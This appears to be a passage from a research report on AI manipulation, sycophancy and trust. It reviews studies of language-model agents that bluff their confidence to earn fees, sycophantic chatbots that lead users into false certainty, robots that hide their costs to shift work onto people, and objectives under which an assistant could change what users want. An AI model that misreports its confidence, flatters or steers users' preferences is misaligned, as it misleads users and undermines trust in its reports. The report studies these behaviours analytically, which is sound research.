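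People who saw the labels often gave no sign of it in their messages. The researchers classified all 1,927 messages from this group. People simply continued the conversation in 40.5% of them, argued with the substance of the advice in 28.4%, and challenged the assistant's motives in only 4.6%. Those who went along with the assistant more tended to shift their beliefs further, but the correlation was 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in belief change. A cooperative reply is therefore weak evidence that the assistant is persuading the user.

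In DISARM, the assistant wrote down its planned tactic before each reply, and the interface took its labels from that plan. Users of a real manipulative system could not count on having such a plan available. When the researchers tried to label 100 replies from the text alone, two human annotators agreed only moderately (between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and a language model hardly agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11). The experiment also tested the opening warning, tags, explanations and summary together, so the warning may account for much of the effect.

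Nobody in the experiment talked to an honest assistant, so the results can't show whether the labels helped people judge how much to trust the assistant or only made them trust it less. After everyone had learned about the manipulation, trust in AI assistants in general had fallen in both groups, and the belief that assistants have users' best interests in mind had fallen further among those who had seen the labels. Adding an honest assistant that is occasionally mislabelled would show whether people can still recognise good advice when the interface warns them against it.

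## Do these models need users to reason badly?

In Smith and colleagues' experiment, people changed their beliefs much less once labels showed them what the assistant was doing. That fits a common view that manipulation exploits the ways people fall short of ideal reasoning. If that view is right, planners that cultivate trust threaten only users with bounded rationality, meaning limited foresight, memory or attention, or a wrong model of the other party.

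### The argument and its premises

Applied to trust, the view has four premises.

1. Someone who reasoned perfectly would change their trust in a system only on evidence about its abilities or aims.
2. A system that raises trust in any other way must therefore be using some limit on the person's reasoning.
3. Using such a limit weakens the person's control over what they believe and do.
4. Influence that weakens this control is manipulation.

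The last two premises follow *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), which describes manipulation as exploiting biases and mental shortcuts in a way that diminishes "cognitive autonomy". *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts this with rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence stands up to the person's scrutiny.

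Probability theory supports the first two premises. Suppose a user knows that half of all assistants are reliable and knows how often each kind flatters. If both kinds flatter equally often, a compliment is no evidence about reliability, so her trust stays at 0.5. If unreliable assistants flatter more, a compliment lowers her trust and the lack of one raises it. Her average trust across all assistants is 0.5 in both cases, and no other pattern of compliments can change it. The flattered user in this report's first worked example, whose expected trust rose from 0.5 to 0.625, can't have been reasoning this way.

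The third premise is weaker. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that people often accept testimony at face value once they judge the source credible, and that testimony is unlikely to be a form of manipulation. Choosing a familiar option without much thought is also sensible when familiar options tend to be better. A system can therefore bypass someone's deliberation without doing anything wrong.

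Manipulation can also work on people who reason well. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists tactics that Irving might use to get Tonya to do what he wants. He could make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his advice, which fits the four premises. He could also let her know that he will sulk or end the friendship if she refuses. Tonya may then give in without reasoning badly, because she would rather comply than lose a friend.

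The premises also don't imply that a perfect reasoner would be safe from loss. Formal models can test that claim by varying how well the user reasons.

### An agent that earns a fee when people use it

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who reasons very well. In each round she has a task, such as adding a feature to a program. She can do it herself, which always works but takes effort, or pay an AI agent to try, for a fee that is less of a burden than the effort. The agent knows whether the task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. It receives the fee whether or not it succeeds.

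Some agents are honest and always report what they know, while others are strategic and report whatever earns them the most in fees. Agents also differ in ability, and more able ones find more tasks easy. The user knows how common each type is, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and correctly anticipates how strategic agents behave. Her only limitation is that she chooses whatever is best in the current round, without planning ahead.

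She should delegate when the chance of success is above

1 − (effort − fee) ÷ value of success.

For example, if success is worth 10, she values her own effort at 6 and the fee is 2, the threshold is 0.6. If the agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, she would like to delegate the easy tasks and do the hard ones herself.

Whether she can rely on a report of high confidence depends on the trust index. This is the odds that such a report comes from an easy task and not from a strategic agent bluffing about a hard one. When her beliefs about honesty and ability are independent, it is

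trust index = P(easy) ÷ (P(strategic) × P(hard)).

If half of tasks are easy and half of agents are honest, the index is 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 2. A confident report then means a 67% chance of success, so she delegates. If only one agent in ten is honest, the index falls to 1.11 and the chance of success falls to 57%, so she does the task herself.

Arghal and colleagues prove that, in a two-round game, strategic agents never report honestly in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour. If the user expected every report to be honest, she would take a confident report to mean that the task was easy. She would blame any failure on bad luck, because even easy tasks sometimes fail. A strategic agent would then bluff, because it could earn the fee without damaging its reputation, and her expectation would be wrong.

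How much the agent bluffs in the first round depends on its reputation and its patience. If its reputation would survive a failure, it bluffs on every hard task. If one failure would cost it the user's trust, it bluffs every time only when

weight on this fee ÷ weight on the next fee > chance of failing a hard task.

With an 80% chance of failure, this happens once the current fee carries more than 44% of the total weight. A more patient agent bluffs only some of the time, and more often when the user trusts it more. Patience makes this agent bluff less, whereas it made Oberman's adviser more likely to cultivate reliance.

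The user's short-sightedness doesn't explain the dishonesty. In the last round there are no later rounds to consider, so a user with perfect foresight would face the same choice as a short-sighted one, and a strategic agent would bluff whenever a confident report got it the task. Arghal and colleagues also note that their short-sighted user is equivalent to a large crowd of anonymous users who share what they learn about the agent. Each may be far-sighted, but none has a reason to test or punish the agent for the others' benefit.

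### A language model in the agent's role

Arghal and colleagues then had a language model play the agent. They gave it the true chance of success on each task, so that false reports could not come from misjudging its own ability. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and on 98% of the easy tasks.

In situations where the theory predicts bluffing on every hard task, the model bluffed on 72% of them. Its stated expectations suggest that it bluffed less than predicted because it underestimated how likely the user was to delegate after a confident report and how secure its own reputation was. On average, it put the chance that she would delegate at 68% when she was certain to. A model with a more accurate picture of the user might therefore bluff more.

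In a second test, the model estimated its chances of answering multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly, once when asked directly and once as the agent in the game.

| | Asked directly | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average overconfidence | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence in right answers minus wrong answers | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy when reported confidence was at least 0.90 | 86.8% | 74.0% |

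To calculate the harm to users, the researchers combined the bluffing measured in the first test with the mathematical user. An honest agent would leave her better off than doing everything herself. A user who believes the model's reports loses 68% of that gain. A user who knows exactly how often the model bluffs, and responds as well as possible, recovers 29% of the loss. The other 71%, or about 48% of the possible gain, can't be recovered because the reports no longer contain the information she would need to tell easy tasks from hard ones.

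A user who reasons well, and so has accurate beliefs, never ends up worse off with the agent than without it, because she can always do the work herself. But a user who believes every report would do better without agents if all of them are strategic and fewer than 64% are of high ability.

The figures come from one language model in a stylised game, with no human participants. Real users are unlikely to know how often an agent bluffs, but they can sometimes check its work before paying for it, which the game doesn't allow.

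### False certainty in ideal reasoners

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2026) models a user who talks to a chatbot about whether a claim is true, such as the claim that vaccines are safe. At first she thinks it equally likely to be true or false. Each round of the conversation has four steps.

1. She states an opinion, choosing each side with a probability equal to her current belief in it.
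2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each points to the truth with probability 0.6 and to the falsehood with probability 0.4.
3. With probability π the chatbot is sycophantic and makes whatever claim best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent the evidence. Otherwise it reports one of the two pieces at random.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

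In the first version, the user is naive and believes that the chatbot always reports evidence at random. Each message multiplies or divides her odds on the falsehood by 1.5, so she becomes 99% sure of it once she has received twelve more messages for it than against it. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral and counted how often it happened within 100 rounds, in 10,000 simulated conversations for each value of π.

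The rate was close to zero with an impartial chatbot and significantly higher even at π = 0.1. It rose with π and reached 50% at π = 1, where every message confirms what the user has just said and the direction of the early messages determines what she ends up believing.

The rise comes from feedback between her opinions and the chatbot's replies. If *b* is her belief in the falsehood, the next message supports the falsehood with probability

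(1 − π) × 0.4 + π × b.

At π = 0.5, this exceeds one half once *b* is above 0.6, so each message is then more likely to mislead her than to correct her. As she becomes more misled, she asks for confirmation of the falsehood more often. The chatbot only agrees with whatever she says and has no aim of convincing her of anything.

Forbidding the chatbot to invent evidence helps but doesn't stop the spirals, because the chatbot can still choose which true fact to mention. When the user states the falsehood, at least one of the two facts the chatbot can choose from supports it 64% of the time, compared with 40% for a fact picked at random.

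The spirals result mostly from the user's assumption that the chatbot is impartial. In another version of the model, she knows that it may be sycophantic, starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, and infers both π and the truth from its messages. Spirals are then much less common at every level of sycophancy, though for π between 0.1 and 0.5 they are still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. At higher values of π, the user can detect the sycophancy from the messages. Sycophancy is harder to detect in a chatbot that selects among true facts than in one that invents evidence, and the first kind misleads the informed user more often.

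If an informed user's model of the chatbot is correct, the chance that she ever becomes 99% sure of a falsehood she first thought 50% likely is at most 1 in 99. This mathematical limit applies to the average over all the values of π she considered possible, so the rate for a particular value can be higher. Still, the difference between 50% for the naive user and about 1% for the informed one comes mostly from the naive user's wrong model of the chatbot. The title's "ideal Bayesians" is accurate for both users only if a false belief about the chatbot doesn't count as a failure of rationality.

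Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reach a similar conclusion about the naive user and test it on 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. After each guess, a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 offered another sequence that fitted the rule. When the sequences came from a random list, 29.5% of people found the rule, compared with 8.4% when the chatbot was instructed to confirm their guess and 5.9% when it had no instructions about how to choose sequences. Confidence rose about as much with the ordinary chatbot as with versions instructed to be sycophantic.

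The random list may have had an advantage besides being impartial, because a random sequence can break several wrong patterns at once. Only 14.1% of people found the rule when they saw sequences chosen to contradict their guess. More people also dropped out of the random condition.

### A user who takes the robot at face value

The naive user in the previous models is wrong about how the chatbot selects evidence, while the one in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) is wrong about why a robot acts as it does. The user and the robot set a table in two turns, and each can bring up to two plates per turn, though never at the same time. Each scores one point for every plate on the table, minus a cost that grows with the square of the number they carry in a turn, so each does better when the other does the carrying. The user doesn't know how high the robot's carrying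 cost is.

In the case they analyse, the robot doesn't much mind carrying plates. If the person knew this, the robot would bring two plates in each turn and she would bring none. But if the robot brings just one plate in the first turn, it looks as if it finds carrying them a burden, so the person brings two in the second turn while the robot does nothing.

Losey and Sadigh compare a trusting person with a rational one. The trusting person assumes the robot acts as if she already knew its costs, so she takes the single plate at face value. The rational person realises the robot may be trying to influence her.

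| What the person knows | Robot brings | Person brings | Robot's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's true cost | 2, then 2 | Nothing | 2.4 | 4 |
| Any cost in a wide range is equally likely (trusting or rational person) | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| The cost is probably low (trusting person) | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| The cost is probably low (rational person) | 2, then 2 | Nothing | 2.4 | 4 |

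Good reasoning helps the person only if she already has reason to think that carrying two plates is little burden for the robot. If every level of burden in the range seems equally likely, she knows that some robots bring one plate as a trick, but enough others find two a real burden that helping is still her best choice. The robot's private information is enough to make her lose two points.

Losey and Sadigh tried the trusting model on ten people who used a keyboard to balance a pole on a simulated cart. One robot always helped, while the other unbalanced the pole at the start so that the person would take over. People did more of the work with the second robot, and the pole stayed upright for less of the time. They rated their understanding of the two robots about equally, yet many wrongly concluded that the second robot's goal wasn't to keep the pole upright. The sample is tiny, and the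 researchers scripted the robot's behaviour instead of computing it from the model.

### Users who follow a fixed rule

The simplest users are those in the Beta model and in Oberman's recursion. They update their trust or reliance by a fixed formula without interpreting the system's behaviour, so they have limited memory and no model of the speaker's aims.

Users who follow fixed rules are easy to steer, but steering doesn't always leave them worse off. In another of Losey and Sadigh's simulations, a person and a robot push a table towards a goal. Whenever the robot's push differs from what the person expected, the person adjusts their estimate of how much weight the robot gives to avoiding effort by a fixed step. The robot does best by first pulling the table the wrong way, which convinces the person to take over. This lowers the total cost for both of them compared with a robot that pushes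 straightforwardly. One likely reason is that the simulated people began by greatly underestimating the weight the robot gave to avoiding effort, so raising their estimate at first made it more accurate. When the person didn't learn from the robot's actions at all, the misleading pull often wasted effort.

Some models combine good and bad reasoning in one person. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), a rational part of the user decides whether to engage with a recommender system, and an impulsive part decides how long to stay. The paper analyses how far ahead the rational part, which discounts the future, must look to align the algorithm with the user's interests. Foresight lets users train the system, for instance by ignoring a video they would enjoy now so that they see fewer like it later.

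The table shows what each user lacks and whether better reasoning would help.

| User | Limit on reasoning | Would removing the limit protect the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Losey and Sadigh's rational person | None, but she doesn't know the robot's costs | There is no limit to remove, and she can still lose |
| Chandra and colleagues' informed user | None, but she doesn't know how sycophantic the chatbot is | There is no limit to remove, and spirals still occur occasionally |
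| Arghal and colleagues' user | Foresight | Not in the last round |
| Chandra and colleagues' naive user | Wrong model of the speaker | Mostly |
| Losey and Sadigh's trusting person | Wrong model of the speaker | Only if she also expects the robot's costs to be low |
| Users in the Beta model and Oberman's recursion | Memory, and no model of the speaker | The models don't cover this, because the rule never changes |

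### Real people and a flattering adviser

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) gives the best evidence so far on how sycophancy affects ordinary choices. In the study, 1,510 US adults each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger or how to invest some money. People first said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once, talked to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or talked to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

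The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning, and it tended to agree and flatter in all thirty tasks. Yet talking to it brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Without a chatbot, their choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the conversation reduced this gap by 0.22. On tasks with a correct answer, people's errors also became smaller. Most of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed had expected the chatbot to push people further in the direction they were leaning.

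The more sycophantic version drew 77% of its considerations from the person's own side, and the gap between the two groups was about the same as without a chatbot, so the extra sycophancy cancelled most of the effect. Compared with the ordinary chatbot, the more sycophantic version also made people more certain of their choices and reduced their errors by less, although the difference in errors wasn't always significant.

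Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that even a biased adviser mentions things people have overlooked, and that people may discount flattery as employers discount a glowing reference. Someone who discounts flattery is more like Chandra and colleagues' informed user than their naive one. People who used AI at least once a week moved further from their initial leaning, which is consistent with learning to discount flattery, though frequent users may differ in other ways.

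These results don't rule out delusional spirals. A three-minute chat is too short for the feedback to build up over a hundred rounds, and an average over thousands of conversations could hide a few people who became certain of something false. In Chandra and colleagues' model, too, some users of a sycophantic chatbot become certain of the truth while others spiral.

The extreme cases look very different from this experiment. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them and whose logs showed signs of delusion. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained markers of sycophancy. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after messages expressing romantic interest or friendship. The researchers selected these people because something had gone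 wrong, so the logs can't show how common such spirals are or whether sycophancy caused them. Chandra and colleagues mention two well-known cases in which users continued to spiral even after they came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering them.

Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Cheng and colleagues found the reverse when people discussed their own conflicts, but they compared the sycophantic chatbot with one that didn't take the person's side. People may like an ordinary amount of flattery and be put off by more, or they may want it mainly when their own conduct is in question.

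### Loss, manipulation and inflated trust

Fully rational users can still lose. Losey and Sadigh's rational person loses two points because the robot knows something she doesn't and has a reason to hide it. In the Confidence Game, even a user who knows how often the agent bluffs can't recover information that its reports no longer contain. Bounded rationality doesn't always cause a loss, as the table-pushing simulation shows, but it can make losses much larger. Most of the spirals in Chandra and colleagues' simulations depend on the user having a wrong model of the chatbot.

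Whether manipulation requires bounded rationality depends on the definition. It does if manipulation means exploiting biases and shortcuts. In the example of the robot with the plates, when all costs seem equally likely, the robot brings a single plate to mislead the person, and she ends up with 2 points instead of 4, whether she is trusting or rational. Oddly, under this definition the robot manipulates her only if she is trusting, although its action, its reason and the result are the same in both cases.

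Definitions that focus on the influencer avoid this. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) finds that notions of manipulation depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm, all of which are the same for both people. Philosophers have also described manipulation as trickery, an attempt to make someone violate what the manipulator takes to be norms of belief, desire or emotion. But *Interpersonal Manipulation* argues that this account fails too, and *An Elusive Concept* (2025) suggests that no definition will capture the concept. Without an agreed definition, the case of the plates is a good reason not to judge manipulation by the user's reasoning.

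Bounded rationality is necessary in a narrower case, where a system raises users' average trust above what the evidence supports. A system can't do this if users start with accurate expectations, know how each kind of system behaves, and update correctly. A planner that flatters everyone to increase trust therefore needs users who fail at least one of these conditions.

That limit applies to trust because trust is an expectation, which can be right or wrong. Bayes' rule does not limit liking or attachment in this way, because they are not expectations. A person could judge a companion's reliability perfectly, know why it is affectionate, and still be sad when the conversations end.

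## What should be maximised when the user's own preferences shift?

A user who comes to trust an assistant more will follow more of its advice, but she may still want the same things. Attachment can also change what she wants. Oberman's model leaves out that kind of influence, and the table-clearing robot's scoring rule stayed the same however the person changed, so in both cases every outcome can be evaluated with one fixed reward. If the user's preferences shift, someone has to decide which preferences the system should serve.

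### One event, two scores

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces the dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP) for this problem. It has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩. As in an ordinary MDP, S is the set of states of the outside world and A is the set of actions the system can take. Θ, T and R_θ allow for changes in the person.

- Θ is the set of reward parameters. Each θ stands for a condition the person's mind can be in, including any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how they judge events.
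- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the transition model, which gives the probability of the next state and the next θ together.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is a family of reward functions, one for each θ.

In a DR-MDP, an event has a separate score for each θ, rather than the single score it has in an ordinary MDP. A person in one condition can also score events that happen while they are in another. In the paper's main example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob at first scores being shown them at −100, even for a future in which he believes them. Once he believes them, he scores it at 100, even for a future in which he has stopped believing them. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single policy is best according to every θ the person could reach.

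The planner is assumed to know every preference state θ and how the user's preferences change, but that isn't enough to choose a policy. The designer must also supply a utility function U over whole histories to determine which θ's scores count at each moment. The problem then becomes an ordinary MDP again, because the designer can add the full history to the state and give U as the reward at the end.

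### Friends or the companion

The numbers in this example are invented. A woman uses a companion app for ten weeks, and each week the companion has one of two styles. She spends her evenings with friends in weeks with the plain style, which lets conversations end, and with the companion in weeks with the inviting style, which keeps her talking. After three weeks of the inviting style, her preferences change permanently.

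| Value of a week to her | Evenings with friends | Evenings with the companion |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 6 | 2 |
| After three inviting weeks | 3 | 8 |

The better style depends on which preferences score the ten weeks.

| Preferences used | Always plain | Always inviting |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 10 × 6 = 60 | 10 × 2 = 20 |
| Current, week by week | 10 × 6 = 60 | 3 × 2 + 7 × 8 = 62 |
| Final | 10 × 6 = 60 | 10 × 8 = 80 |

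The plain style scores best under her initial preferences, and the inviting style scores best under the other two. Mixing the styles never scores higher than the better single style. In the last row, each policy is scored by the preferences it leaves her with, so the inviting companion gets full credit even for the three weeks she disliked at the time.

The result for current preferences is fragile because it assumes that a point means the same before and after the change. If she just used smaller numbers later on, and gave the companion 4 instead of 8, the inviting style would score 34. The result also depends on what the numbers measure. The month-long trials found that wanting can rise while liking falls, so the 8 might reflect how often she opens the app, when her enjoyment would justify only a 5. With a 5, the inviting style scores 41 under current preferences and 50 under final ones,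 and the plain style wins in every row.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. The table applies each one to the companion example, assuming that the plain style is equivalent to the system doing nothing.

| Objective | How it scores a policy | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time Reward | By her preferences in each week | Inviting |
| Final Reward | By her preferences at the end | Inviting |
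| Initial Reward | By her preferences at the start | Plain |
| Natural Shifts Reward | By the preferences she would have had each week without the system | Plain |
| Constrained RT Reward | As Real-time Reward, but only among policies that leave her preferences to develop as they would have without the system | Plain |
| Myopic Reward | By her current preferences, counting only the present week | Plain |
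| Privileged Reward | By one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | By every set of preferences she could reach, none of which may rate it below doing nothing | Plain |

Real-time Reward favours moving people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, and can do so even when they object both before and after the change. In one of the paper's examples, a person at first gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. After being influenced, they give 25 and 20. They prefer being left alone in both cases, yet the optimal policy influences them at every step except the last, because the 20 points for influence under the new preferences exceed the 5 points for being left alone under the original ones.

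Final Reward allows still more influence, because the person's objections along the way don't count if they approve in the end. In Bob's case, it makes influence optimal even when the system has only one step.

Under Initial Reward, a change of mind can't alter the scores, which makes the objective look safer but can also lock in preferences the user later drops. If the designer first records the woman's preferences after she has become attached, the objective favours the inviting style from then on, and if she began to miss her friends, it would favour winning her back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. The objective can also push people away from the preferences it serves. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it won't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him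 there after he comes to hate the life, even though each step scores −10 by his new standards. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises a related worry about whole societies, that a system tied to people's past preferences fits them less and less as norms change.

Natural Shifts Reward avoids some lock-in by judging outcomes by the preferences the user would have developed without the system. The system would still push the poet into poetry, because he would have kept his ambition without it. Constrained RT Reward forbids any influence on preferences, good or bad, and in most of the paper's examples the only optimal policy is to do nothing.

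Myopic Reward doesn't reward influence that takes time to have an effect, but it permits influence that raises reward immediately. It would also keep Bob a conspiracy theorist once he had become one. Privileged Reward is only as good as the designer's choice of preferences, and it can fail in the same way as Initial Reward does with the poet.

ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, combines two conditions. Unambiguous desirability requires every reachable version of the person to rate the policy at least as highly as inaction. Pareto efficiency rules out a policy if another qualifying one is better for some version and worse for none. The objective allows some influence. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every possible Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst, so the system may encourage either career. In the companion example, a single week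 of the inviting style loses 4 points by the woman's initial preferences, so only the plain style qualifies.

Carroll and colleagues conclude from a handful of small examples that each objective either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. A counterexample can show that an objective isn't safe everywhere, but not how often it would fail in real use. What counts as undesirable is also partly their own judgement, and they invite readers to disagree.

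They match the objectives to existing training methods, using simplifying assumptions such as that everyone's preferences change in the same way. Training a recommender on clicks resembles Real-time Reward, because people click on what they want at that moment. Training a chatbot on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after every reply, and optimising over the whole conversation, would also resemble Real-time Reward. If users rated only the finished conversation, training would resemble Final Reward. Learning a user's preferences once, and then training a therapy chatbot on long simulated conversations, would resemble Initial Reward. The chatbot might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the user endorsed at the start but would later have questioned.

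### The same numbers with another story

A second example in the paper has exactly the same mathematics as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores nudges at −100. Once energised, she scores them at 100, including nudges given while she is tired. Many people who object to what happens to Bob would approve of the nudge.

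Suppose the inviting style instead encourages a shy person to spend his evenings at a choir. He gives the choir 2 points at first and 8 after three weeks, while his score for evenings at home falls from 6 to 3. The numbers are the same as in the companion example, but this change looks like growth. An objective that uses only the rewards and transitions must choose the same policy in both cases, so it can't encourage the choir without also encouraging the companion.

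A modeller could answer that the example omits important facts, such as whether the companion made her feel guilty for leaving, and that a fuller state would include them. Carroll and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that anyone could list and measure all the relevant facts for a system that talks about everything.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) gives a real example of the same difficulty. The study followed people's moral judgements over several sessions, and some participants based their later judgements on fewer features of each case. An AI system should follow their earlier answers if they had stopped thinking about all the information, but their later answers if they had worked out what mattered to them. The designer can't tell which happened from the change in answers alone, and so needs to know what caused it.

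### Looking less far ahead

A planner with a short horizon often has less incentive to change the user's preferences. In the companion example, the inviting style loses 4 points a week relative to the plain style for the first three weeks and then gains 2 a week under current preferences. It breaks even at nine weeks, so a planner that looks eight weeks ahead keeps to the plain style.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a setting without randomness, where a person has two reward functions and can't return to the first after changing to the second. If some policy can earn a higher average reward after influencing the person than any policy can earn without influence, then influence is optimal under Real-time Reward over a long enough horizon. A short horizon also prevents the planner from learning any form of influence that takes more steps than it considers.

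This protection fails when influencing users brings an immediate reward. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces readers' trust later, so recommenders that optimise over the shortest horizon are the most likely to promote it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Warmth in chatbots may be closer to clickbait than to the example above because, as Kirk and colleagues point out, it appeals most in the single interactions from which developers typically collect users' preferences.

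Adjusting the horizon is therefore a matter of trial and error. In one case that Carroll and colleagues construct, influence is impossible with a horizon of one step, possible but not worthwhile from two to five, optimal from six to fifteen, and no longer worthwhile from sixteen. In another, influence is optimal exactly when the horizon is odd. A real system also has many ways to influence people, and a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait may be long enough to reward building habits in users.

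It can also be unclear how far ahead a system is planning. Suppose an assistant chooses whichever reply gives the highest predicted chance that the user will still be subscribed next month. It considers only one reply at a time, but its predictions are based on past conversations, so they include the effects of whatever the assistant usually did next. If the developer keeps collecting new conversations and refitting the predictions, the process amounts to policy iteration, a standard method in reinforcement learning. With accurate predictions, it converges on the policy that a planner with a long horizon would choose.

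Real predictions are rough and users' circumstances change, so the process may never get that far. Carroll and colleagues say nobody has yet studied how much these problems limit it. Mladenov and colleagues' work on slow effects suggests the limits could be large, since the value of a gradual change is easily lost in estimation error. But a developer who wants a guarantee has to shorten both the period the assistant plans over and the period the training signal covers. The resulting assistant would be worse at anything whose benefits take time to appear, such as a course of lessons.

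### How the person would have changed anyway

Natural Shifts Reward and Constrained RT Reward both use a baseline of how the person's preferences would have developed without the system. This is appealing because people change for many reasons, and a baseline separates the changes the system causes from the rest.

But the changes that would have happened anyway aren't always good. Suppose the woman's friends are moving away, and her preferences would have shifted to the second set after five weeks even without the companion. Natural Shifts Reward then scores the first five weeks by the first set and the rest by the second, whatever the companion does. The best policy is to be plain for five weeks and inviting for the next five, which scores 5 × 6 + 5 × 8 = 70, against 45 for staying plain. The companion therefore becomes inviting just as she is losing her friends. A person who cared about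 her might have helped her find new friends, but this objective gives no credit for leading her to better preferences than those she would have developed anyway.

Inaction is also hard to define for a chatbot, which has to answer somehow. Social media researchers have compared algorithms with a chronological feed, random recommendations and no platform at all, and still disagree about which comparison is appropriate. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that no design is neutral. They draw on research in psychology and economics to argue that people form preferences by using tools, dealing with others and even answering questions about what they prefer. On that view, the woman had no finished set of preferences for the companion to leave alone.

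A baseline can be useful even if it isn't neutral. If researchers randomly assign some people to go without an AI companion, and those who have one drift away from their friends faster, developers should care about that effect. But the comparison only gives an average effect, so a planner can't use it to determine what a particular user would have come to want.

Kanwal and Tran propose controlling how preferences develop instead of searching for the right fixed target. They want preferences to develop in a way that is coherent, endorsed on reflection, grounded in good information, protected from manipulation and empowering. They also divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. The woman may want the companion tonight and still think of herself as someone who turns up for her friends. The DR-MDP could include both facts in θ, but R_θ would have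 to combine them into one number, and the 8 in the example doesn't show any conflict between them.

### Asking for the user's endorsement

The user may be able to tell growth from manipulation even if outsiders can't. Carroll and colleagues describe a debate about this among writers on "nudges", small interventions that steer people's choices. Paul and Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that they are better off. Pettigrew objects that a manipulative nudge may also change that judgement, and suggests that the person should approve of the nudge both before and after it.

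The inviting companion passes the first test because it scores 80 by the woman's later preferences, while the plain style scores 30. It fails the second because it scores only 20 by her earlier preferences, and the plain style scores 60. Unambiguous desirability extends Pettigrew's test from a single nudge to a policy with many steps.

Requiring approval at both times gives each version of the person a veto. Tired Diana can block the exercise that energised Diana would be glad of, and a heavy drinker could block the treatment he would later be grateful for. One answer is to weigh the versions against each other, and Pettigrew has proposed a theory of personal decisions that does this. If the woman's later preferences get weight *w* and her earlier ones 1 − *w*, the inviting style wins when

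20(1 − w) + 80w > 60(1 − w) + 30w,

which means when *w* is above 4/9, or about 0.44. The weights make the compromise explicit, but someone still has to set them. Carroll and colleagues add that if people reconsider the weights at every decision, even reasonable weights can produce plans that contradict one another.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) does not treat approval as enough, and distinguishes satisfying a preference that a system has induced from the flourishing that goes with an "informed, reflectively endorsed, and revisable commitment". Revisability is the easiest of these conditions to check in a model. If a few plain weeks could bring back the woman's earlier preferences, she could try the companion and change her mind. In the example they can't, so by the time she approves of the companion, she can no longer return to her earlier preferences.

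Any form of endorsement becomes less reliable once a developer trains on it. A companion rewarded for the user's approval at the end is optimising something very close to Final Reward, and flattery may be the easiest way to win that approval. Asking the user beforehand avoids this problem, because the companion hasn't yet had a chance to influence her answer. But she then has to judge a way of life she hasn't tried, and some philosophers argue that choices that change who a person is have no rational basis.

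She may find it easier to judge how the change comes about. She might accept coming to prefer the companion because the conversations were good, but not because it made her feel guilty about leaving. A DR-MDP can represent this preference only indirectly, because its reward functions score states and actions, not changes from one θ to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending it to cover such changes, which would let users rule out methods of influence in advance without fixing their future preferences. However, users could rule out only methods they had thought of.

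### When a fixed reward is enough

A POMDP with a fixed reward is enough to predict what a given planner will do, even to a user whose preferences shift. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, simulated social media users whose political beliefs change in response to what a recommender shows them. He trained some recommenders to polarise these users and others to do the opposite. A modeller can predict how such a system behaves from its training reward and a model of how beliefs change, but these don't determine whether the users end up better off.

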